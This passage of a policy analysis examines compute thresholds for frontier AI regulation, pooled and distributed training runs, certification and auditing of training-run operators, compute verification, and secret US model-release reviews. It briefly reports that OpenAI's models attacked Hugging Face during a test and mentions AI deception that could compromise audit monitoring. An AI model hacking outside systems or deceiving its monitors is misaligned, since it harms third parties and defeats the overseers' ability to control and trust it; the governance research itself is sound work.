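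INTELLECT-1, at 6 × 10²² FLOP, falls below every threshold. Covenant-72B used nearly five times the EU's lower threshold, but would have needed about 21 times as much compute to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest pooled runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, they would pass 10²⁵ after about a year and 10²⁶ after 21 months.

The EU's compute thresholds are flexible. The Commission's guidelines treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can also generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a model has systemic risk, but the provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk for its capabilities, and it can change the 10²⁵ figure without new legislation.

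California's legislators gave officials less discretion. According to the California State Assembly, they narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents by raising the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as the other two states with frontier AI laws, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring both.

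Crossing a compute threshold does not bring every incident under the law. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, California officials concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 53 separately defines which incidents developers must report, and Pho does not suggest that the models fell below the compute threshold.

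Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10²³ operations, instead of 10²⁶, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A run the size of Covenant-72B would have crossed the lower threshold if trained on such data. The lower threshold accounted for the danger that a small model can pose in a specialised field, which a single threshold for all models does not address. Current American laws have no equivalent.

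### Should the law count operations or their effect?

Training at several sites gives a worse model for the same number of FLOP. The losses that Epoch AI gives, 1.5-fold at eight sites and roughly sixfold at 10,000, both fit the formula

C_eff = C / M^0.195

where M is the number of sites and C_eff is the compute that a single-site run would need to produce an equally good model. The exponent is log 1.5 / log 8. By this formula, INTELLECT-1, with 14 groups of machines, had an effective compute of about 3.6 × 10²², and Covenant-72B, with about 17 peers, had 2.8 × 10²³. Both models used different settings from the experiments behind the formula, so these are only rough figures.

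An operator might reasonably ask for the discount. If the law is meant to cover capable models, an eight-site run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is no more worrying than a single-site run of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, yet only the eight-site run would fall under SB 53.

But the discount depends on the synchronisation method, which keeps improving. The regulator would have to judge every new technique, usually on evidence from the operator that wanted the discount. Adjusting for the losses from distance while ignoring the much larger gains from better data and algorithms would also be inconsistent. The law should count raw operations, because two inspectors can check them and get the same answer. An operator just above a threshold could still use the effective figure to argue for lighter duties, where the law allows it.

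### Why legislators chose compute

The main advantage of measuring compute is that the operator can estimate the total before training starts, when it chooses the number of parameters and tokens. It can then file the estimate while a regulator still has time to ask questions. The EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission relies on this. Pooled runs are less predictable because participation varies, but the operator can update its estimate as the run proceeds.

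Anyone who downloads an open model can count its parameters, so that part of the estimate is easy to check. The number of training tokens is harder to confirm because it can't easily be determined from the weights, so an inspector would need the training logs.

The other argument is that compute predicts capability. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) cites more than a decade of evidence for scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers use more computing power. The relation is strong enough for a threshold to separate a student's project from a leading laboratory's model, which spares thousands of small developers from testing models that could not plausibly cause a disaster. But being just above or below the threshold does not show whether a model is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum similarly considers compute a useful proxy until better measures mature, and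 suggests it could be one of several triggers for testing a model directly.

### How quickly a fixed line loses its meaning

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, the compute needed to match a given model after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / 6ᵗ

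where C₀ is the compute the model originally took. What took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years and 4.6 × 10²³ after three. The last figure is slightly less than Covenant-72B used. A threshold loses a factor of ten in roughly 15 months, which is less time than many legislatures need to pass a law.

However, the formula poorly predicts what small operators achieve. Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023, took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By March 2026, sixfold annual efficiency gains should have cut the compute needed to match it to about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Covenant-72B used about 70 times that much and scored only slightly higher on MMLU. The efficiency lost by training at many sites explains less than a factor of two of this gap. MMLU is only one test, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

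Another part of the explanation, from Davidson (2026) in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, is that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Companies also keep some of their best methods secret. It may therefore take longer than the sixfold rate implies for pooled runs to become dangerous at low compute, though published methods could shorten the delay.

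A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP already misses some frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. backslashN reports a clarification that the figure includes post-training as well as pre-training.

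SB 53 uses the same threshold to define a frontier model, so most of the year's Claude models may fall outside California's definition, even though some were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, because its largest models may well have used more compute than that. Nesov guesses that the Mythos and Fable models did.

backslashN worries that international agreements based on watching large computing clusters may no longer work. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later methods are three times as efficient, a copycat would still need 10²⁶. Both figures are guesses, but the point is sound: the disclosure shortens the time such an agreement would buy without making compute irrelevant. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

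### The quarrel over 10²⁵

In October 2026, *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the EU's figure and is a tenth of California's. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft put the company's policy proposals into legislative language and had been shared with a small number of congressional offices. He added that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

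David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to the threshold. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms, which would help established companies against their rivals.

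Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed line of 10²⁵. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. Some models at or near the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they may be at less than ten times the line.

The prediction about start-ups is stronger. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ about $140 million. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, and more will cross the threshold as chips get cheaper. A compliance bill of $1 million would add 7% to the cost of a $14 million run but only 0.1% to that of a $1 billion run. How much this matters depends on the duties. A start-up can easily file its name and a compute estimate, but may struggle to pay for months of outside testing.

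The dispute reflects two aims that would move the threshold in opposite directions. To keep covering models with the same capability, legislators would have to lower it about sixfold each year. To keep covering only the few largest developers, they would have to raise it about fivefold each year, the rate at which frontier compute has grown. After two years, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 900. Sacks wants the second approach. Anthropic's figure fits the first, because SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶, lowered sixfold a year, would fall to roughly 10²⁵ in the 15 months after Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025.

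Safety advocates attacked the draft for different reasons. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and thought the draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. A low threshold does little good if the duties it triggers are weak, or if the bill removes existing powers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

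Anthropic's chief executive then proposed a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposed legislation would combine mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, limits on AI systems building their own successors, and government control over the pace of frontier development. Government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

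Amodei designed these measures for large companies, and some would not suit a pooled run well. An evaluator could join Covenant AI's staff, but would see little of the contributors' machines. The waiting period would last longer than the 40 days Pluralis-8B took to train. The problem is theoretical for now, because the largest pooled run is far below 10²⁵.

### What else could trigger a duty?

Regulators care about what a model can do, but capability tests cannot replace compute thresholds for deciding whether training may begin, because they need a model to test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A legal threshold that depended on one test would need replacing whenever models became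 too capable for that test.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree on common limits for pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not go beyond each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a FLOP count, loss takes better algorithms into account, and pooled runs already measure it, as Gauntlet did to score updates. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss ignores reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Regulators would also need every developer to use the same test text and keep it out of the training data.

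Spending is easier for legislators to understand. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, with compute valued at average cloud prices. That valuation method would matter in pooled runs, where contributors may donate their machines and the operator may pay almost nothing. At the assumed price above, the compute for Covenant-72B would be worth about $670,000. However, a fixed dollar threshold allows more FLOP as chips get cheaper, so it would stop covering dangerous models even sooner than a fixed compute threshold.

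A company-size test protects small firms better than any other test. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, and more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or revenue. It also lists 500 employees working on AI and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and a new state commission could adjust the compute figure. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a measure that combines such signs of scale with a capability threshold, which the commission would define.

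Tests based on company size work for Anthropic or Google, but a small company that coordinates a very large pooled run could fall outside them, just as it could fall below New York's revenue threshold. Revenue is a poor basis for deciding whether an operator has to identify itself, though it is a sensible way to decide how much the operator should pay for audits.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would count compute by company instead of by run. Each company would log all its computing in GPU-hours, sort it into categories such as research and customer service, and publish audited totals. In their example, a company that slowed down would cut the share of its compute used to make models more capable from 66% to 20%. They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. These accounts would include the failed experiments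 that the Frontier Model Forum leaves out. But a pooled run uses other people's machines, so per-run totals would still be necessary because the operator's accounts might show hardly any computing.

California's latest proposals rely less on size. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies and for a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The power to cap depends on an activity, which a developer could engage in below any compute threshold. Congress is considering an updated FRONTIER Act that adds this kind of self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Officials would have to decide how much help from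 AI turns ordinary research into self-improvement, which is much harder to measure than FLOP.

Unlike these alternatives, compute lets a regulator identify, before training starts, an unknown start-up that is about to coordinate a very large run. It should therefore remain the first test for registration, and capability tests should determine how strictly the regulator treats the finished model. The regulator should review the compute threshold every year and, like the European Commission, be able to designate a capable model that falls below it. California's law requires an annual review, but nobody can act on the results without a new law.

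## Certifying an operator: levels, evidence, certifiers and sanctions

A compute threshold determines which operators have extra duties, but somebody still has to check that they carry them out. Certification is one way to do this. An operator applies and submits evidence. If it passes the certifier's examination, it receives a certificate at a stated level, which the certifier must then monitor and renew. The operator can appeal against a refusal, suspension or withdrawal.

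### What the certificate covers

A certificate could cover a model, a data centre or an operator. For Covenant-72B, a model certificate would cover how the published weights performed in safety tests. A data-centre certificate would cover the guards, locks and networks at one site, which makes little sense for a run whose participants joined and left. An operator certificate would cover who owns Covenant AI, which compute providers can influence it, whom it answers to and whether it can halt a run.

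*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for auditing the whole company. Its lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI developers. An accurate audit of one model can still mislead, because the developer may keep research versions with fewer safeguards, or protect its public service well but leave the stored weights exposed. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, a certificate for released models would not have applied.

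A weakness of certifying the operator is that its compute providers, contributors and data may all change from one run to the next, even if its owners stay the same. The certificate should therefore have an annex for each large run, filed under the run number in the public register. The certifier could then suspend one annex without interrupting the operator's other work.

### Strictness and depth

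A single certification scale hides the difference between how strict a requirement is and how thoroughly compliance has been checked. Suppose one operator undertakes to keep its weights safe from a foreign intelligence service, and offers only its own word that it does. Another undertakes to keep out amateur thieves, and inspectors have spent a year confirming that it does. Most people would probably assume that the operator with the higher grade had both the stricter requirement and the more thorough check.

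The European Union's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) combines the two. It sets three levels for digital products, services and processes: "basic", "substantial" and "high". Article 52, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 CSA*, ties the level to how likely and how serious an incident would be. At higher levels a product must resist more skilled attackers, and the examiner must do more. A review of documents can be enough for "basic", while "high" requires simulated attacks by skilled testers. Manufacturers may assess their own products at "basic", according to *The European Cybersecurity Act* (2019), a guide from the digital security industry group Eurosmart. The EU's scheme for IT products, the EUCC, is stricter. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) limits it to the upper two levels and rules out self-assessment.

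| Scheme | Subject | What rises with the level |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cybersecurity Act, three levels | Digital products, services and processes | Strictness and depth together |
| Common Criteria, seven levels | IT products | Depth of evaluation |
| RAND security levels, five | Protection of model weights | Strictness: the skill of the attacker the developer can stop |
| AI Assurance Levels, four | AI developers | Depth of audit |

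The Common Criteria, the international standard behind the EUCC, grades how thoroughly an examiner tested a product's security claims, so a product with modest claims can receive a high grade. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, defines security levels by the attackers a developer can stop, from amateurs at level 1 to the most determined operations of the most capable states at level 5. A developer could announce that it had reached level 3 without anyone having checked.

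Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure how much confidence an audit justifies. The researchers point out that an auditor could, in principle, conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What could escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system through its normal interface, and some internal documents | Undisclosed runs, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
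| AAL-2 | Months at least | Samples of training logs, compute records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and hidden runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

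In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and the top two levels possibly in 2027, with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 for the most advanced developers. An assessment at either level would not reliably uncover a secret training run, which is a serious gap for rules that depend on a compute threshold.

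Audits could also be expensive for small operators relative to their training runs. At the rental price assumed earlier, the computing for Covenant-72B was worth about $670,000, so an AAL-1 audit might have cost between 45% and 90% as much as the run.

A certificate for operators should therefore carry two grades, one for how strict the requirements are and one for how thoroughly they are checked. For example, every operator has to name its owners, but a regulator could accept a company extract from a small operator and demand bank records from a large one. A single grade is easier to defend for a smart card, because a product that must resist skilled attackers also needs skilled testers. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) proposes to replace the whole Cybersecurity Act, so the EU may revise its own levels.

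### Evidence for the three requirements

For public identification, the application would include the company extract, the share register and the answers to the five questions about control. The certifier can test those answers by picking a random number and asking the operator to publish it from the accounts that control the training code, the stored data and the page where the model will appear. If the number appears, the operator holds the keys to those accounts, but somebody else may hold copies, as the Bittensor dispute illustrated. The certifier should therefore also read the log of past changes and interview the people who made them. A paid stand-in with genuine keys could still pass these checks. Payments are harder to fake, and if the money for the run comes from a company missing from the ownership list, the certifier should find out why.

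To check independence, the certifier would start with the documents behind the five-part test. An operator could leave out a side letter that changes a contract, so the certifier should get a second copy of the documents from the compute provider, just as a financial auditor checks a client's statement with the bank. An operator could also repay a loan the day before the inspection and borrow the money again a week later, or rehearse a move to another provider on machines it had booked months ahead. The certifier should therefore look at figures for the whole year and set the date of the rehearsal at short notice.

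Democratic accountability is the hardest requirement to check, because an operator's paperwork can be perfect while the public has no influence. The certifier would start with the document that gives a panel, trust or regulator its power, and grade each decision separately, as in the democracy levels. An operator that reports consulting 50,000 people about its chatbot's tone, for example, may have decided alone to release the weights. The certifier would then trace several real decisions from the first objection to the result.

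The best evidence would be a case in which the operator had to act against its own wishes. If there is no such case, the operator may have behaved well. The certifier should ask panel members, without the operator present, what they requested and what information the operator refused to give them.

An operator may also refuse to show the certifier something. Brundage and colleagues borrow a rule from financial auditing that the auditor should count a refusal against the company unless it has a good reason. Without that rule, an operator with something to hide would do better to withhold a document than to produce it.

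### Checking the compute total

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none of them has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report. The paper rated 20 possible mechanisms by readiness. Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, while meters built into chips would need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to spread widely. Current NVIDIA chips have counters, but these were designed to find faults, and the chips' owners can access them through the chip's own software.

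The certifier can use bills to calculate an upper limit on the compute used and compare it with the operator's token count. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, proposes that frontier companies keep a broader record, similar to Dean and Larsen's accounts of computing by purpose, and that outside auditors verify it. The record is meant to make it possible to slow AI development and prove that it has slowed.

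A company could deceive the auditors in two ways. It could mislabel work they can see, for example by recording a training run as customer service, or it could use machines they don't know about. If a company with 100,000 chips declared only 80,000, and each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, the undeclared 20,000 could perform 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, nearly seven times the EU's higher threshold. The auditor therefore needs to check the company's own list of chips against electricity bills and records from sellers and landlords.

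An inventory is less useful in a pooled run, because the operator may own no machines. The certifier could instead pick updates at random from the coordinator's log, ask the contributors for their records, and repeat a few steps from a saved checkpoint to see whether the result is close to the original. A small operator could afford these checks. They would show whether the logged work took place, but not whether the log is complete.

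### Cryptographic proofs of training

A certifier may one day be able to verify a run without seeing the model or the training text. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, describe a design that works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of the model's design, the training text and the starting weights.
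2. During training, the chips calculate fingerprints of selected intermediate results. A device that the auditor trusts separately records fingerprints of the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks some steps at random. The developer repeats them from stored weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation followed the declared design and matches the earlier fingerprints, but reveals nothing else.

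Random checks are effective because the developer cannot know which steps the auditor will choose. If a fraction f of the steps is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of steps were false, checking 300 steps at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false step. But the method would catch only false steps in the declared run, so a developer could prove every step of that run and still train a second model on other machines.

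Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's extra costs would be 2% to 10% of the training budget for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most of that would come from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time, which they normally don't. Earlier researchers had put the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training. Nobody has built the system yet. The design has 13 open problems, and a proof of concept ready for use would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. Ansari likewise ranks proof of training among the least mature mechanisms.

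The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training in more than one data centre. The last exclusion rules out every distributed training run. Pooled runs would be especially difficult, because contributors use different chips and send updates over home connections where the auditor has no device. For the next few years, certifiers will have to rely on records and repeated samples.

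### Who certifies, and who pays

A regulator could examine operators itself or leave the work to private firms. In the electricity sector, national regulators certify grid companies themselves. The EU's cybersecurity rules combine the two approaches. According to Eurosmart, national authorities accredit the bodies that carry out assessments, supervise certificates and issue some certificates themselves. A similar division would suit training-run operators, with accredited firms doing most of the examination and the regulator able to overrule them.

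Compute providers that own part of an operator, and ministries that fund one, are ineligible as certifiers for the reasons given earlier. Brundage and colleagues would also bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. For a pooled run that pays in tokens, the same rule should cover the network's tokens, because their price may fall when a certifier reports a problem.

Expertise is scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. Many other experts used to work for AI companies and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that some of these experts could do narrow tasks, provided they disclose their shares and work under a lead auditor who has none.

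Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their income. A certifier whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. There may not be that many operators that need the deepest checks, so the limit could be higher at first, or certifiers could earn part of their income from smaller AI companies.

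An operator that chooses and pays its certifier can shop around for a lenient one. Paying the same fee whatever the result helps only partly, because the certifier may still hope for next year's contract. Insurers could pay the certifier instead, since they would lose money if they misjudged the risk. But an insurer has little reason to investigate potential losses above its policy limit.

Brundage and colleagues want more research before anyone settles on a payment model. For large operators, a levy that the regulator collects and spends looks like the best option, because the regulator could also assign the certifier. Even a 0.1% levy on Anthropic's $45.8 billion annual bill for longer-term capacity would raise about $46 million, enough for some 45 audits at $1 million each. The levy could also pay for checks on small operators.

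Certifiers also need oversight. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues propose an equivalent for AI that could repeat a sample of audits each year and withdraw accreditation from audit firms that missed obvious problems. They also suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved the quality of financial audits.

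The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already includes a weak form of outside checking. Signatories must get independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. At the time of Brundage and colleagues' paper, Meta and Chinese AI companies had not signed the code.

### From grant to withdrawal

The Commission's EUCC regulation has separate articles on issuing, reviewing and withdrawing certificates, and on monitoring their holders. An EUCC certificate is normally valid for up to five years. That term may suit a smart card, which leaves the factory in its final form, better than a pooled training run, which can start and finish in 40 days.

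An operator's certificate should lapse when the facts it was based on change. The certifier would list those facts when granting the certificate: the owners, the main compute providers, the people who can halt the run, the planned compute and the conditions for release. The operator would have to report any change to them. Brundage and colleagues recommend yearly or half-yearly checks for things that change slowly, such as management, and extra reviews after events such as a new training run or a serious incident. At the highest levels, software could monitor continuously for unannounced changes.

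They acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review. Reviewing every software update would leave certifiers no time for other work. A practical rule would require a review when a change could affect whether the operator meets a certified requirement. For example, a change in who holds the key that stops the run would require a review, but a new graphics card in a contributor's home would not.

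Suspension should not automatically stop a run. If an operator files its ownership update a week late, the certifier could suspend the certificate and forbid a release until the operator corrects the entry, while training continues. But if the operator has lost the ability to halt the run, it should save a checkpoint and stop. The certifier would withdraw the certificate if the operator had submitted false evidence or failed to fix a problem by the deadline. Withdrawal would bar the operator from further large runs.

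The operator should be able to appeal to someone other than the certifier, first the regulator and then a court. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2981* (2024), on certifying digital identity wallets, has an article on complaints and appeals. A stop order should remain in force during the appeal, because the run might otherwise finish before the hearing. People outside the operator also need a way to complain, since an operator will not appeal against a certificate it should not have received.

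### Fines and public notice

Fines are the usual penalty, but a fixed amount can be trivial for one operator and ruinous for another. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.7% of the $140 million cost of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A fine of 3% of turnover matters to a large company, but the Commission may be unable to collect €15 million from a start-up with few assets.

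Public notice costs little and can do the operator more damage. The register would give the date and reason for each suspended certificate, and contributors who looked up the run number could decide whether to keep lending their machines. Customers and insurers might also react. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before buying frontier AI. A notice about a security flaw should leave out the details until the operator has fixed it, and the register should show a successful appeal as prominently as the suspension.

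### Compute providers as gatekeepers

An operator that ignores fines and bad publicity still needs computers. A law could oblige compute providers to check a customer's certificate before supplying computers for a large run, much as banks must identify their customers before opening an account. The provider would look up the run number, confirm that the customer is the certified operator or acts for it, and record the computing it supplies. It would not need to read the code or judge whether the run was safe.

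Ansari considers such checks technically simple for one provider, but expects customers to evade them by dividing their orders. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. Suppose each provider had to check any customer that reached a tenth of that, about 690,000 chip-hours. An operator could split the run evenly across 12 providers, use about 579,000 chip-hours at each, and never trigger a check. The regulator therefore needs a running total across providers. A dishonest operator could order under 12 company names, so the providers would also have to report the owners behind each customer.

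Providers could use software to find customers who hide what they are doing. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as electricity use and network traffic. Nobody has tested this systematically against people trying to avoid detection, and accuracy falls when training is spread over several providers. Even if no customers tried to avoid detection, there would be many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the software classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 19 of the training runs and 49 of the other jobs. A flag is therefore a good reason to question the customer but a poor reason to stop the job, which could be something else, such as a climate simulation.

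In a pooled run, the duty would fall on the network that recruits contributors, because a person lending one graphics card cannot be expected to investigate the operator. Putting the certificate number in the settings file would at least let contributors check it automatically. The rule would be weaker against a company like Google, whose cloud division would be checking its own researchers, and against foreign providers willing to serve customers that other providers have refused.

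### Permission without published criteria

The United States showed how a government can control model releases without a certificate when it issued Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. The order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, explains that developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A classified process would determine which models the framework covered. The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

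On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them. They were unavailable for 19 days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to limit the release. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

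Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the secrecy, which would let a president favour friends. Conner gives the hypothetical example of one political party getting early access to a new model before an election while the other does not.

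The administration disputes the description. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). OpenAI formally agreed to the delay, but it did so two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, so its consent is weak evidence that the system was voluntary. The government could also make the framework binding in practice through its purchasing contracts, as Tillipman (2026) points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*. A general licensing requirement would be harder to impose. An analysis in Just Security argues that it would need authority from Congress and that courts would otherwise block it.

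The administration completed the framework by early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the text, the names of participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the framework is only seven pages long. The largest companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan (2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A small operator therefore cannot prepare for a review as its largest competitors can.

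Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could use published test questions to train models to pass. De Mooy notes that export rules have long combined public thresholds, such as the strength of encryption, with classified methods of assessment. The same approach would work here. De Mooy also asks for a maximum review period, a fixed list of possible decisions, written reasons, a right of appeal and public statistics. About 100 organisations had received early access to models by August, and none of the criteria for choosing them were public.

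The framework would do little about pooled runs. It leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so it would not cover Covenant AI's model, whose weights were published. It also covers the release of finished models rather than their training, so an operator could train one without any review of its owners, compute providers or ability to stop the run.

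De Mooy proposes that a developer should be free to release its model if the government misses the deadline. This would prevent officials from blocking a company by doing nothing. The same rule would work well for permission to start a run, because a regulator can halt the run later. It is riskier for releasing weights, which nobody can recall. If the regulator needs more time to decide on a release of weights, it should have to ask a court for a short extension and give its reasons.

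## A worked scheme that ties requirements to levels and thresholds

A regulator that publishes its criteria has to say which duties apply to training runs of each size. Several proposals would already impose stricter duties on runs that use more compute, mostly to stop dangerous runs altogether.

### Proposals with two lines

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed scheme, a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government would have to report it before it began and give the treaty's technical body access to the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could later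 order a pause. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the treaty. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, but governments can still try to prevent large changes to them.

These thresholds are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, was already over the ceiling in 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and that better algorithms keep reducing the amount. They estimate that a run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which is too much compute for a hobbyist to use by accident. That estimate assumes the chips run at peak speed, and at a more realistic 40% of peak the run would take 18 days.

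This treaty would allow few, if any, pooled training runs. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, and chips that work together over a network would count as one group. Each Covenant-72B participant had to provide eight B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so even one participant would exceed the limit.

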